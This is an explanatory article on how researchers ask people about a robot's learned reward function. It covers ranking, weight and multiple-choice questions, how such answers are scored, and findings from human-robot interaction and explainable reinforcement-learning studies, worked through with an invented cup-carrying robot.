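# Asking people what a robot's reward is: ranking, weight and multiple-choice questions

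## What the questions measure and the reward they ask about

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each situation a robot can be in, or to each route it can take. The robot tries to make that number as large as possible. Engineers can write the rule by hand, but a robot can also learn it from people's demonstrations and corrections, in which case nobody has written it down. The person who taught the robot may be wrong about what it learned. Researchers in human-robot interaction check people's understanding by asking them which aspects of the task affect the reward, their order of importance, and how much each one counts.

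### The reward as a weighted sum

The usual reward in this work is a sum. A designer picks a handful of features, which are measurable aspects of the task such as the length of the path or how close the arm comes to a laptop. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how strongly the feature counts and in which direction. The reward of a situation s is then

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

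where φ(s) holds the feature values in s and w holds the weights. A reward of this form is a linear reward. To score a whole route, the robot adds up the rewards of the situations along it, which gives the same result as totalling each feature along the route and weighting the totals. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, wrote the reward this way for a robot arm, with the example of an arm that carries a coffee mug while a person sits nearby. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, and the arm planned whichever route scored highest under its current weights.

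An invented example, the cup robot, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The robot carries a cup across a table that has a laptop on it and a person beside it. Its reward penalises four features, so all the weights are negative. Each feature is measured over the whole route and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the laptop | −4 |
| Cup height above the table | −2 |
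| Path length | −1 |
| Closeness to the person | −0.5 |

Suppose the robot can go straight across, close to the laptop, with feature values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the order of the table. The reward is −3.2 − 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.05 = −4.05. It can also go around on the person's side, with values of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, for a reward of −0.8 − 0.6 − 0.6 − 0.35 = −2.35. The second reward is higher, so the robot takes the detour. The longer path and the closer pass by the person together lower the reward by 0.7, but staying away from the laptop raises it by 2.4.

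Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a setup similar to the cup robot in a real laboratory. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, an arm carried a coffee cup over a cluttered table, with features for distance to a laptop, height above the table, distance to a person and how upright the cup stayed.

### How a robot learns a reward its teacher did not mean

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalized the situation in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A human and a robot both get the human's reward, but at the start only the human knows what it is, so the robot has to infer it from what the human does. When the robot infers the reward from demonstrations, the method is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the robot looks for weights under which those demonstrations would be good choices.

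Demonstrations can leave a weight undetermined. Merker and colleagues explain this with a model in which the chance that a person demonstrates a route grows with exp(Σ βᵢwᵢφᵢ), where wᵢ is the weight the person has in mind for feature i and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to that feature while demonstrating. The two numbers appear only as a product, so if βᵢ is close to zero, every value of wᵢ fits the demonstrations about equally well. The robot then cannot tell a teacher who doesn't care about the feature from one who was busy with something else. Suppose the cup robot's teacher wants it to keep well clear of the person, but she concentrated on the laptop while demonstrating and passed the person at all sorts of distances, and the robot learned a weight of −0.5.

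Corrections have a similar problem. In the simplest learning rule that Losey and colleagues derive, the robot compares the route it had planned with the route that a person's push implies, and shifts every weight in proportion to the change in that feature:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the person's route − feature on the robot's route)

where α sets the size of the step. Take α = 1 and a push that cuts the cup robot's closeness to the laptop by 0.4 while lengthening the path by 0.3. The laptop weight moves from −4 to −4.4, as the person wanted. The path weight moves from −1 to −0.7, and the robot now tolerates long routes more than before, which the person never asked for. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their remedy is to guess the single feature the person most likely meant and to update only that one.

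The remedy works within the features that the robot already has. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) studied robots that must learn the feature too. They point out that dragging an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge and changes its posture. They set a harmless cup next to the laptop and gave their learning models traces in which the arm moved away from both. None of the models learned that the laptop was the thing to avoid. When the traces kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one of the models got close to the true feature. The researchers produced these traces themselves, so the test gives little evidence of how ordinary users would fare, but the ambiguity is in the corrections, so a careful user would run into it too.

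A person can also teach a robot by choosing the better of two behaviours. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that the robot learns the wrong reward more often when the data contain features that do not affect the preferences, or when the choices are noisy. A robot that optimises the wrong reward scores well on that reward and badly on the true one.

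### Why a teacher's belief matters

*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between what a robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. The gap matters because teachers choose their next lesson by what they think is missing. If the cup robot's teacher believes it already keeps well away from the person, she has no reason to demonstrate that again, and the weight stays at −0.5.

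Watching a robot does not reliably show people which part of its reward is wrong. Merker and colleagues had twelve people guide a real arm through the cup task under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations, first ran a route under its current reward, or named the feature it was unsure about. Judging by what participants said they had emphasised, those who had watched the route often picked the wrong feature to fix. On average, the learned reward improved only in the naming condition, by 0.021 on a normalised scale, and worsened by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two. This somewhat overstates the benefit of naming, because the learning algorithm also gave extra credit to the named feature in that condition. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The misidentified features are therefore stronger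 evidence about what people believe.

Other studies found similar results. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had learners signal their best guess at the teacher's next move, first to 87 online participants and then through a real robot's gaze. The feedback could improve both the teaching and the teachers' estimate of what the learner understood. Simulated teachers who got no feedback clearly overestimated the learner. According to *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019), replaying situations the teacher had already demonstrated did not give enough guidance, and useful feedback had to show how well the learner generalises.

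People will even think a robot is learning when it isn't. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness still led teachers to adjust their timing and exaggerate their demonstrations. So a teacher's effort or confidence is poor evidence that she knows what the robot has learned, and someone has to ask her.

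### Three direct questions and a prediction task

A direct question is a question about the reward, and it comes in three main forms.

- A ranking question asks for an order. For the cup robot: "Put these in order, from what the robot cares about most to what it cares about least: staying away from the laptop, keeping the cup low, keeping the path short, staying away from the person."
- A weight question asks for amounts: "Divide 100 points among these four according to how much each one counts for the robot."
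- A multiple-choice question offers complete candidates: "Which description fits the robot? (A) It avoids the laptop above all, then keeps the cup low. (B) It keeps the path short above all, then avoids the laptop. (C) It avoids the person above all, then keeps the cup low."

"Cares about" here means "has a nonzero weight for". The correct order is the one in the table, the correct split is roughly 53, 27, 13 and 7 points, and the correct candidate is A.

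A prediction task does not mention the reward. The person says or shows what the robot would do, and the researcher scores the prediction. For example, the task might be, "The laptop now stands at the left edge of the table. Draw the route the robot will take." *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which participants predict the robot's actions in an environment they have not seen, once right after the teaching and again 24 to 36 hours later.

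Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, introduced the terms for this contrast. They considered only linear rewards and distinguished feature space, which covers the features and their weights, from policy space, which covers behaviour (a policy is the robot's rule for what to do in each situation). They used this distinction to classify first the ways of explaining a reward, and then the ways of testing whether a person had understood it.

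Sanneman and Shah's feature-space assessments are free response and feature sub-selection. In free response, people describe in their own words how they think the robot decides, and researchers code the answer into a set of features and an order of importance. In feature sub-selection, people get a list of possible features, only some of which the robot uses, tick the ones they think matter and give them relative weights. Both are scored by overlap with the robot's real features and orderings, and the feature ranking score uses the same principle. Their policy-space assessments are preference elicitation and best demonstration. In preference elicitation, people pick the best of several routes. In best demonstration, people produce the route they believe is optimal, and the score depends on how close its reward is to the maximum.

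Ranking and weight questions are closely related to feature sub-selection. Multiple-choice questions are harder to classify because preference elicitation also uses multiple choice. A multiple-choice question belongs to feature space if its options describe rewards and to policy space if its options are routes, even if the two kinds look alike on a screen.

Success in one space doesn't guarantee success in the other. Sanneman and Shah note that people may understand every feature and weight and still be unable to turn them into a good plan. Conversely, a participant who believes that the cup robot cares only about avoiding the laptop will correctly pick the detour over the straight route, even though she is missing three of the four features. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, later found by factor analysis that people's agreement with a robot splits into a feature part and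 a policy part.

### Why only relative weights have an answer

If we double all the cup robot's weights, to −8, −4, −2 and −1, the straight route scores −8.1 and the detour −4.7, so the robot still takes the detour. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which of two routes scores higher. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both note that scaling a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are optimal in any environment. The constant must be positive, because a negative one would make the robot head straight for the laptop.

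So four and eight are both correct answers to "How much does the laptop weigh?" when the question is asked by itself. A person can be right or wrong about the ratios between weights, for example that closeness to the laptop counts twice as much as cup height and eight times as much as closeness to the person. Even these ratios depend on the units of the features. If path length ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its weight would have to shrink to −0.1 to produce the same behaviour, so it is a good idea to put all features on a common scale before asking anyone to compare them.

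Scale does affect behaviour when a robot chooses with some randomness. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a larger scale makes such a robot's behaviour less random and a smaller scale makes it more random. Suppose the cup robot picked each route with a probability proportional to exp(reward). With only the two routes to choose from, it would take the detour about 85% of the time with the original weights, about 97% with doubled weights and about 70% with halved weights. Scale then reflects how consistently the robot acts on its reward, and a researcher who wants to know whether people have noticed that should ask about consistency separately.

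Some weights don't affect the robot's behaviour. For example, a fifth feature for the cup robot could reward each step by how much closer it brings the cup to its destination. Every route from the same start to the same destination would collect the same total bonus, so the robot would choose the same route whether the weight on this feature was 0 or 50. A participant could not work out the weight even after studying every route the robot ever took. *Calculus on MDPs* covers the general case, called potential shaping.

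## Asking people to rank what the robot cares about

A ranking question has a definite answer, because rescaling all the weights leaves their order unchanged. People also need to know less to answer it than to answer a weight question. A participant can be sure that the laptop counts for more than the height of the cup without knowing whether it counts for twice or five times as much. The order still depends on the units of the features, so the features need a common scale here too.

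### Full rankings, top choices and pairs

In a full ranking, participants put the whole list in order. For example, in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023), people saw a simplified picture of a reward function and then ranked a preset list of features by importance. A ranking of n features gives n(n − 1)/2 pairwise orderings, such as "the laptop counts for more than path length", so four features give six orderings and eight give 28.

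A top-choice question asks only for the most important feature. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) used one in *GANterfactual-RL* with three software agents that play the Atari game Ms. Pacman, each focusing mainly on one kind of object. For each agent, participants saw five game situations with the action the agent chose, then picked up to two of six objects as most important for its strategy. They earned a point for picking the right object, either alone or with Pacman, because every agent relies on knowing where Pacman is. The 30 participants who saw only these situations averaged 0.8 points out of 3. Another 23, who also saw versions of the situations altered so that the agent would have acted differently, averaged 1.65. Random guessing among the 21 possible answers would average about 0.3.

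The format suits agents with one dominant feature. For the cup robot, it identifies the people who know about the laptop, but it doesn't measure their beliefs about the other three features, and someone who guesses has a one in four chance of being right.

Pairwise questions ask people to compare two features at a time, such as "Which does the robot care about more, staying away from the laptop or keeping the cup low?" Eight features would need 28 such questions, which is a lot to ask, but the answers let the researcher see when people contradict themselves. A participant might put the laptop above cup height, cup height above path length, and path length above the laptop, which no ranking allows. With four features there are 64 ways to answer the six questions, and only 24 of them fit a ranking, so about 62% of people who guess at random will contradict themselves. With three features only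 25% will, so the check is weak for short lists. A full ranking can't reveal guessing this way, because any order a guesser gives is consistent.

### The feature ranking score

The feature ranking score compares a person's orderings with the robot's. Let W_H be the set of pairwise orderings that the person holds and W_R the set that follows from the robot's weights. Then

feature ranking score = |W_H ∩ W_R| / |W_H ∪ W_R|

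which is the number of orderings they share divided by the number that either of them holds.

The cup robot's order is laptop, height, path, person. Suppose a participant answers laptop, path, height, person. She has swapped height and path, so she agrees with the robot on five of the six pairwise orderings. Counting both versions of the swapped pair, the two rankings contain seven different orderings, so her score is 5/7, or 0.71. Kendall's tau, the usual statistic for comparing two rankings, subtracts the wrong orderings from the right ones and divides by the total, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

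The two numbers look similar for a nearly correct answer, but they drift apart as the answers get worse. There are 24 ways to rank four features:

| Wrong orderings | Feature ranking score | Kendall's tau | Rankings out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.33 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.09 | −0.67 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1 |

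A person who ranks four features at random gets a tau of 0 on average but a feature ranking score of about 0.37. A group mean of 0.40 is therefore barely better than chance and doesn't mean that people understood 40% of the reward. Researchers should report the random baseline next to the score to prevent this misreading. The baseline changes slightly with the number of features (0.40 for three, 0.36 for five). One person's high score is weak evidence of understanding, because four of the 24 possible rankings of four features score 0.71 or better.

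The baseline also depends on the version of the score. In Sanneman and Shah's 2021 version, the sets contain both the features and their orderings. If everyone ranks the same four features, the features always match, so a ranking with one pair of neighbours swapped scores 9/11 = 0.82 and random rankings average 0.56. An average of 0.56 under the old definition or 0.37 under the new one means that people learned nothing.

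Some evidence suggests that the score reflects what people have been able to learn. Sanneman and colleagues varied how accurately their simplified pictures conveyed the reward, and measured inaccuracy as the error left when someone predicts the reward from the picture. In a grid-navigation task with 45 participants, scores fell as this error rose, with rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 for the two reward functions tested. In a second task, where the reward depended on colours, the correlations were −0.47 and −0.40. All four were statistically significant.

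The score treats the order of every pair of features as equally important, but some pairs affect the robot's behaviour more than others. Suppose one participant swaps the top two features (height, laptop, path, person) and another swaps the bottom two (laptop, height, person, path). Both score 0.71. If the detour is blocked, the robot must either pass low beside the laptop or lift the cup over it. The low route is the straight one from the earlier example, with a reward of −4.05. The lifted route has feature values of 0.3 for laptop, 0.8 for height, 0.2 for path and 0.1 for person, giving a reward of −3.05, so the robot lifts the cup. If the first participant has the weights of 4 and 2 the wrong way round, she expects the robot to take the low route, which is worse by 1. The second participant predicts the robot's choice correctly. His mistake matters only when the robot has to trade a longer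 path against a closer pass by the person. If two routes match on laptop and height but differ by 0.4 in opposite directions on path and person, he would pick the one that is worse by 0.2.

One remedy is to count each ordering in proportion to the gap between the two weights. For the cup robot, the gaps add up to 11.5, so the top swap scores 9.5/13.5 = 0.70 and the bottom swap 11/12 = 0.92. But this makes the score depend on units again, and more strongly, since the size of the gaps now matters as well as the order. A simpler option is to report, alongside the plain score, the share of participants who put the right feature first.

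### Ties and direction

Whether to allow ties depends partly on the robot's weights. If path length and closeness to the person both had a weight of −1, a forced ranking would make everyone put one above the other, though the robot weights them equally. The robot's weights would order five pairs of features and each participant's ranking would order six, so nobody could score above 5/6.

Suppose the robot's ranking has no ties, but a participant is unsure about one pair and is allowed to leave it tied. She orders the other five of the six pairs correctly and scores 5/6 = 0.83. If she guessed, she would score either 1 or 0.71, which averages 0.86. Guessing therefore scores slightly higher on average than admitting uncertainty, and a bonus for correct answers strengthens the incentive to guess. A researcher who offers "both the same" but not "I don't know" will also record two different beliefs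 as the same answer.

Scoring also needs a rule for ties. If "the same" counts as an ordering, the unsure participant drops to 5/7, just as if she had got the pair backwards. If it doesn't count, there are no orderings to score for a robot with equal weights on everything, so a participant who correctly says that all the features are equal gets 0/0. For robots with real ties, it's better to count "the same" as an answer.

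The feature ranking score ignores direction, because it compares the sizes of the weights without their signs. A person who believed that the cup robot had a weight of +4 on closeness to the laptop, and so would steer towards it, could still give a perfect ranking. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained two Ms. Pacman agents whose rewards had opposite signs. One got +0.5 for every time step it stayed alive and the other got −0.5, so the second tried to die quickly. Participants watched a video of the second agent's decisions in a similar situation and picked its goal from four options. In 21 of 100 answers they chose survival, and in 45 they chose the correct goal.

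A list with items like "staying away from the laptop" reveals the direction. To test whether people know the direction, a researcher can use neutral items such as "distance to the laptop" and first ask about each one: "Does the robot try to get closer to the laptop, try to stay away from it, or does it make no difference?" Participants then rank only the features they think make a difference, and the rest share last place. This also gives them a place to put distractor features. The directions need a separate score, because a person can get all of them right and still get the order wrong.

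### Pairwise questions about driving and Pacman agents

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used pairwise questions to find out which kinds of explanation help people see what an agent prioritises. Their agents were software that learned by trial and error from rewards. In the Highway environment, the agent drives a car on a four-lane road among other cars, and the researchers trained four versions:

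| Highway agent | Changing lanes | Speeding up | Driving in the rightmost lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Citizen | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Fast and Furious | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Dazed and Confused | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Every agent also lost 3 points for a crash, which ended the run.

In the second environment, Ms. Pacman, the agent eats normal pills and power pills while avoiding ghosts. A power pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, and then Pacman can eat them, for more points with each successive ghost. The researchers gave each kind of event a basic reward and trained three agents with different weights on those rewards:

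| | Normal pill | Power pill | Blue ghost | Dying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic reward | 1 | 5 | 20, 40, 80, 160 | −10 |
| Normal Pill agent, weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power Pill agent, weights | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Blue Ghost agent, weights | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |

The study had four conditions, which combined two ways of choosing moments from the agent's play with two ways of showing them. The researchers either drew moments at random or used an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS to select moments where the agent's choice of action made a large difference. Participants saw the moments either as short videos or as still images with bar charts that split the agent's expected future reward by source (lane changes, speed and so on), a technique called reward decomposition. Each participant saw eight moments per agent in Highway or five in Pacman.

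The participants then compared pairs of reward sources. In the Pacman survey, for example, they judged whether Pacman cared more about eating normal pills or power pills, or "cares about both the same". Each person's score was the fraction of comparisons they got right. The researchers recruited 164 people per environment on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept 127 for Highway and 159 for Pacman after applying attention checks and a minimum completion time. They compared conditions with the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in another without assuming that they follow a bell curve.

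| Comparison of correctness rates | Highway | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments with bars vs typical videos | U = 736, p = 0.014 | U = 1187, p < 0.001 |
| Typical moments with bars vs important videos | U = 791, p = 0.017 | U = 1176, p < 0.001 |
| Important moments with bars vs typical videos | U = 532, p = 0.014 | U = 1286, p < 0.001 |
| Important moments with bars vs important videos | U = 571, p = 0.018 | U = 1332, p < 0.001 |
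| Important videos vs typical videos | not significant | U = 935, p = 0.002 |
| Important moments with bars vs typical moments with bars | not significant | not significant |

Wherever the test found a difference, the first condition in the row did better. The bars helped in both environments, and the choice of moments helped only in Pacman. However, with six comparisons per environment, the significance threshold should be stricter than 0.05. Only the Pacman differences remain significant under the simplest correction (0.05/6, or about 0.008).

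The participants with bars did better overall, but they still made many mistakes. Huber and colleagues, who share two authors with this study, put the result for reward decomposition at 60% of the maximum score. The rates for two hard comparisons were much lower:

| Condition | Fast and Furious agent: speed above lane changes | Blue Ghost agent: ghosts above normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Typical moments, video | 0.18 | 0.12 |
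| Important moments, video | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Typical moments, bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Important moments, bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

Someone choosing at random among the three options would be right a third of the time. Participants did no better than that in any condition for the Blue Ghost agent, and for the Fast and Furious agent they did better only in the conditions with bars.

The bars show the same categories that the questions ask about, so a participant could read the answer off the chart. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. The bars were also not the only difference between the conditions, since participants with bars saw still images and the others saw videos. The study gives good evidence that people can read priorities from a chart of priorities, but much less evidence about whether they could work them out from behaviour.

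### The same task a year later

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, reused the pairwise task with three Highway agents whose reward values match those of Good Citizen, Fast and Furious, and Dazed and Confused. They added a new type of explanation, a video that shows the car's actual path beside the path it would have taken had the agent chosen its second-best action. In the first study, with 115 people after exclusions, each person saw one type of explanation. The mean correctness rate was 0.31 for plain summaries, 0.42 for the new videos, 0.45 for reward decomposition and 0.64 for the new videos and reward decomposition together. In the second study, 49 people saw the last three types in turn, and the mean rates were 0.40, 0.48 and 0.63. The combination beat each of its parts in both studies (p < 0.001), and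 the parts did not differ significantly. The combination always came last in the second study, so practice may explain some of its lead there, but not in the first study.

The score expected from random guessing matters as much for pairwise questions as for full rankings. Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation alone as better than random. That is right if participants could also answer "both the same", because guessing among three options gives 0.33. But the example question in the paper offers only two options, high speed or lane change. Guessing between two gives 0.5, and only the combination of explanations beats that.

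The combination brought the largest gain with the first agent, whose reward values are 8 for the rightmost lane and 3 for changing lanes. These two preferences are hard to tell apart because an agent often has to change lanes to reach the rightmost one. For this agent, the paper's table gives the rightmost lane the higher reward, but its text has lane changes as the first preference.

Participants' confidence did not reflect how often they were right. In the first study, mean confidence was between 3.8 and 4.04 out of 5 for the three explanations, although correctness rates ranged from 0.42 to 0.64. The combined explanation helped participants, but 26 of the 49 in the second study ranked it last in preference.

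### What "cares about most" means

To score a ranking, the researcher needs to know the right order, and the Pacman agents show that looking up the weights may not be enough to find it. The Normal Pill agent has the same weight on every component, and a normal pill earns it less reward than anything else it can eat. Yet it went mainly after normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them. The four power pills are worth 20 points in total, so 21 normal pills are worth more.

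Septon and colleagues settled the right answers by observing each agent's actions and expected rewards over several full games before the experiment. The resulting order differs from the orders that the reward itself suggests:

| Agent | Order by weight | Order by reward for one item (weight × basic reward) | Order the researchers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal Pill | all equal | ghost, power pill, normal pill | normal pill, power pill, ghost |
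| Power Pill | power pill, then the other two equal | power pill, ghost, normal pill | power pill, then the other two equal |
| Blue Ghost | ghost, then the other two equal | ghost, power pill, normal pill | ghost, normal pill, power pill |

For the Normal Pill agent, a participant who ranked the components by reward per item would get every comparison wrong, because that order is the exact reverse of the one the researchers used. A participant who correctly believed that the weights were equal and answered "both the same" throughout would also get every comparison wrong. The instructions made it natural to compare weights, since they explained that agents may give different weights to the components and gave the example that one agent "might care more about eating normal pills". But they also included a clip in which Pacman goes straight for a power pill, as a sign that it is interested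 in power pills, which suggests judging by behaviour instead. Some of the answers counted as mistakes may therefore have been correct under a different reading of the question.

Judging by behaviour also has problems. The researchers based the right answers partly on expected rewards, which the bar charts showed, so participants who saw the bars had an advantage under this definition. Behaviour also depends on how training went, so a researcher can't tell what an agent will pursue from the reward table alone. The "Blue-Ghost" agent of Huber and colleagues learned from the game's default points, 10 for a normal pill, 50 for a power pill and 200 to 1,600 for ghosts. These are in the same ratio as the Normal Pill agent's rewards, but the Blue-Ghost agent ended up focused on ghosts and the Normal Pill agent on pills. The Normal Pill agent also had a penalty for dying, and the two agents trained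 with different versions of the learning algorithm, which may explain the difference.

The cup robot has the same ambiguity. If the laptop is in a far corner, a typical route might have feature values of 0.05 for the laptop, 0.5 for height, 0.4 for path length and 0.3 for the person. The penalties are then 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.15, so cup height accounts for more than half of the total although the laptop has twice its weight. But a large penalty doesn't necessarily affect what the robot does. When the robot chose between the straight route and the detour, the height penalty was 0.6 on both, so it didn't affect the choice, whereas without the laptop penalty the robot would have gone straight.

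"Cares about most" can therefore mean the largest weight, the largest share of the total reward, or the largest influence on the robot's choices. The question should make clear which one it means:

- For the weights: "Imagine that each of these goes from its lowest to its highest level while the others stay the same. Which change would lower the robot's score the most?"
- For the share of the total: "Over a whole game, what earns the agent more points, all the normal pills it eats or all the power pills?"
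- For the influence on choices: "If the robot ignored one of these, which would change its route most often?"

In games with countable items, the question can also compare single items: "What earns the agent more points, one normal pill or one power pill?"

Each version of the question needs its own answer key. The order of the weights comes directly from the reward, if the features share a scale. The shares come from adding up each component over many runs. To measure influence, the researcher can set one weight at a time to zero, let the robot plan again and count how often its route changes. It's worth working out all three orders before recruiting anyone. If they match, participants can read the question in any of these ways without losing points. If they differ, a practice question about a different robot, with the answer explained afterwards, can show participants which sense the researcher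 means.

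## Asking people how much each feature weighs

A person can rank the cup robot's features perfectly and still not know how long a detour the robot would make to avoid the laptop, because that depends on the sizes of the weights. Decision analysts help people choose between jobs or cars by having them say how much each attribute matters, and they have compared ways of asking for such weights for decades. Their participants usually report their own preferences, so researchers can show that the answers are unstable or contradict each other, but can't check them against correct answers as they can with a robot's weights. This literature is therefore a better guide to how people use numbers than to how well they will know a robot.

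### Ways to ask

Most weight questions take one of these forms. The correct answers are in the order laptop, height, path, person.

| Format | Question about the cup robot | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders | "From 0 to 100, how much does each of these count for the robot?" | Any numbers in the ratio 8:4:2:1 |
| 100 points | "Divide 100 points among these four." | 53, 27, 13, 7 |
| Ratio to the top feature | "Give 100 to the one that counts most. How much do the others count in comparison?" | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 |
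| Ratio to the bottom feature | "Give 10 to the one that counts least. How much do the others count in comparison?" | 80, 40, 20, 10 |
| Swing | "Imagine a route that is as bad as possible on all four. Which one would the robot most want to move from worst to best? Give that change 100 and rate the other three changes against it." | 100, 50, 25, 12.5 |

Sliders are easy to explain, and a slider with zero in the middle can also record whether people want more or less of a feature, which dividing points cannot. But participants can push every slider to the right. Dividing 100 points among the features prevents this, but raising one feature means lowering another, so participants have to keep doing arithmetic.

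Having to make the weights add up to a fixed total seems to make people's answers less consistent. Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000), in *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, had people weigh attributes on two occasions, either by rating each one or by dividing 100 points among them, and then used the answers to choose between simulated options. A person's first and second sets of ratings led to the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 74% for points. People also preferred rating.

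Reliable answers can still be wrong. Bottomley and Doyle (2013), in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgements elicited by direct rating*, tested accuracy by asking people to judge the lengths of lines in bar charts, which have a true answer. Individuals were more accurate when they rated the lines than when they divided 100 points among them, but the two formats did equally well when individual answers were combined into group estimates. So ratings are the better choice for scoring individuals, and either format will do for the average of a condition. However, people can see a line but have to work out the weight a robot gives a feature, so the experiment tests only how accurately they turn a belief into a number.

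The choice of reference feature matters too. Bottomley and Doyle (2001), in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, compared plain ratings with ratios to the most important attribute and ratios to the least important one. Ratios to the least important attribute did worst. They led to the same choice on only 75% of occasions, and people liked this method least. For the cup robot, this method would also mean starting from the feature that participants probably know least about.

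### People choose from a small set of numbers

The format affects the size of the answers as well as their reliability. In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997), 407 people, most of them students, compared three jobs they might take. Each person picked two to five attributes, such as salary, and weighed them with five methods. When people gave whatever numbers they liked, their most important attribute was on average 1.3 to 1.6 times as heavy as the second. When they started with the least important attribute and worked up, it was 1.5 to 1.8 times as heavy.

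The fifth method had participants compare attributes in pairs, using phrases such as "strongly more important", which stood for a ratio of 5. This gave an average of 3.8 to 3.9. For other participants, the same phrases stood for smaller ratios, such as 2.33 for "strongly more important", and the average was 2.2 to 2.4. Both groups chose each phrase about equally often. They seem to have been responding to the words, so the researchers' table for converting phrases to ratios largely determined the weights.

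Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen conclude that people pick their answers from a limited set of numbers. In the swing questions, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, and very few went below 10. With four attributes, the heaviest weight was on average 3.8 times the lightest when people gave free numbers, and 3.5 times with swing questions. The cup robot's heaviest weight is eight times its lightest. The participants may really have had preferences this even, so the study doesn't prove that people flatten weights. But if they do, someone who understands the cup robot well will still report weights that are too close together. Even a person who knows the exact shares and rounds them to tens would answer 50, 30, 10, 10, which gives path length and closeness to the person the same weight.

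A researcher comparing two groups, or the same people before and after watching the robot, should use one format throughout. Switching from sliders to points between measurements could change people's answers in a way that looks like learning.

### Units and ranges

Suppose the cup robot's shortest possible route is 1 metre long and its longest is 3 metres, and the path-length scale runs from 0 for the shortest to 1 for the longest. The weight of −1 on that scale equals −0.5 per metre or −0.005 per centimetre, so the robot takes the same routes whichever unit is used. But if the other features are left as they are, the correct number of points for path length is 13 on the 0-to-1 scale, 7 in metres and 0.08 in centimetres. The question "How much does path length count?" therefore has no correct answer until the participant knows how large a change in path length it refers to.

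Stating the range solves the problem in theory, but the correct answer then depends on the range. If somebody clears the table so that the longest route is 1.5 metres, the range is a quarter of what it was, and going from the best to the worst path length lowers the reward by 0.25 instead of 1. The correct division of points changes from 53, 27, 13, 7 to 59, 30, 4, 7, even though the robot hasn't changed. Participants have to cut the points for path length by more than two thirds, from 13 to 4.

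*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) found that when the range of outcomes changed, people's weights changed less than the theory requires. This happened both when people stated ratios directly and when the researchers worked out the weights by regression, though the shortfall was smaller with regression.

*Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three kinds of question in two experiments: a plain rating of importance, the swing question, and a trade-off question, in which people adjust one of two options until they like both equally. The plain ratings did not change with the range. Swing and trade-off answers did, but less than they should have.

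*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) puts such results on a common index, which is 0 if people leave their weights alone when the range changes and 1 if they adjust them exactly as needed. Fischer's plain ratings score 0.12, the swing answers 0.62 and the trade-off answers 0.63 to 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results average 0.34. Fischer's explanation is that people take the range into account to the extent that the question makes them compare changes in one attribute with changes in another. A swing question does this explicitly, because it asks people to rate the change from worst to best.

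For the cup robot, the first swing question would describe a 3-metre route that runs right beside the laptop, with the cup held as high as possible, and brushes past the person. A participant who knows the robot would change the laptop feature first and give that change 100. The next question would be "How much is it worth to the robot to shorten the path from 3 metres to 1, if keeping away from the laptop is worth 100?" The correct answer is 25, whichever unit the engineers used. If the longest route is 1.5 metres, the change is from 1.5 metres to 1 and the correct answer is about 6.

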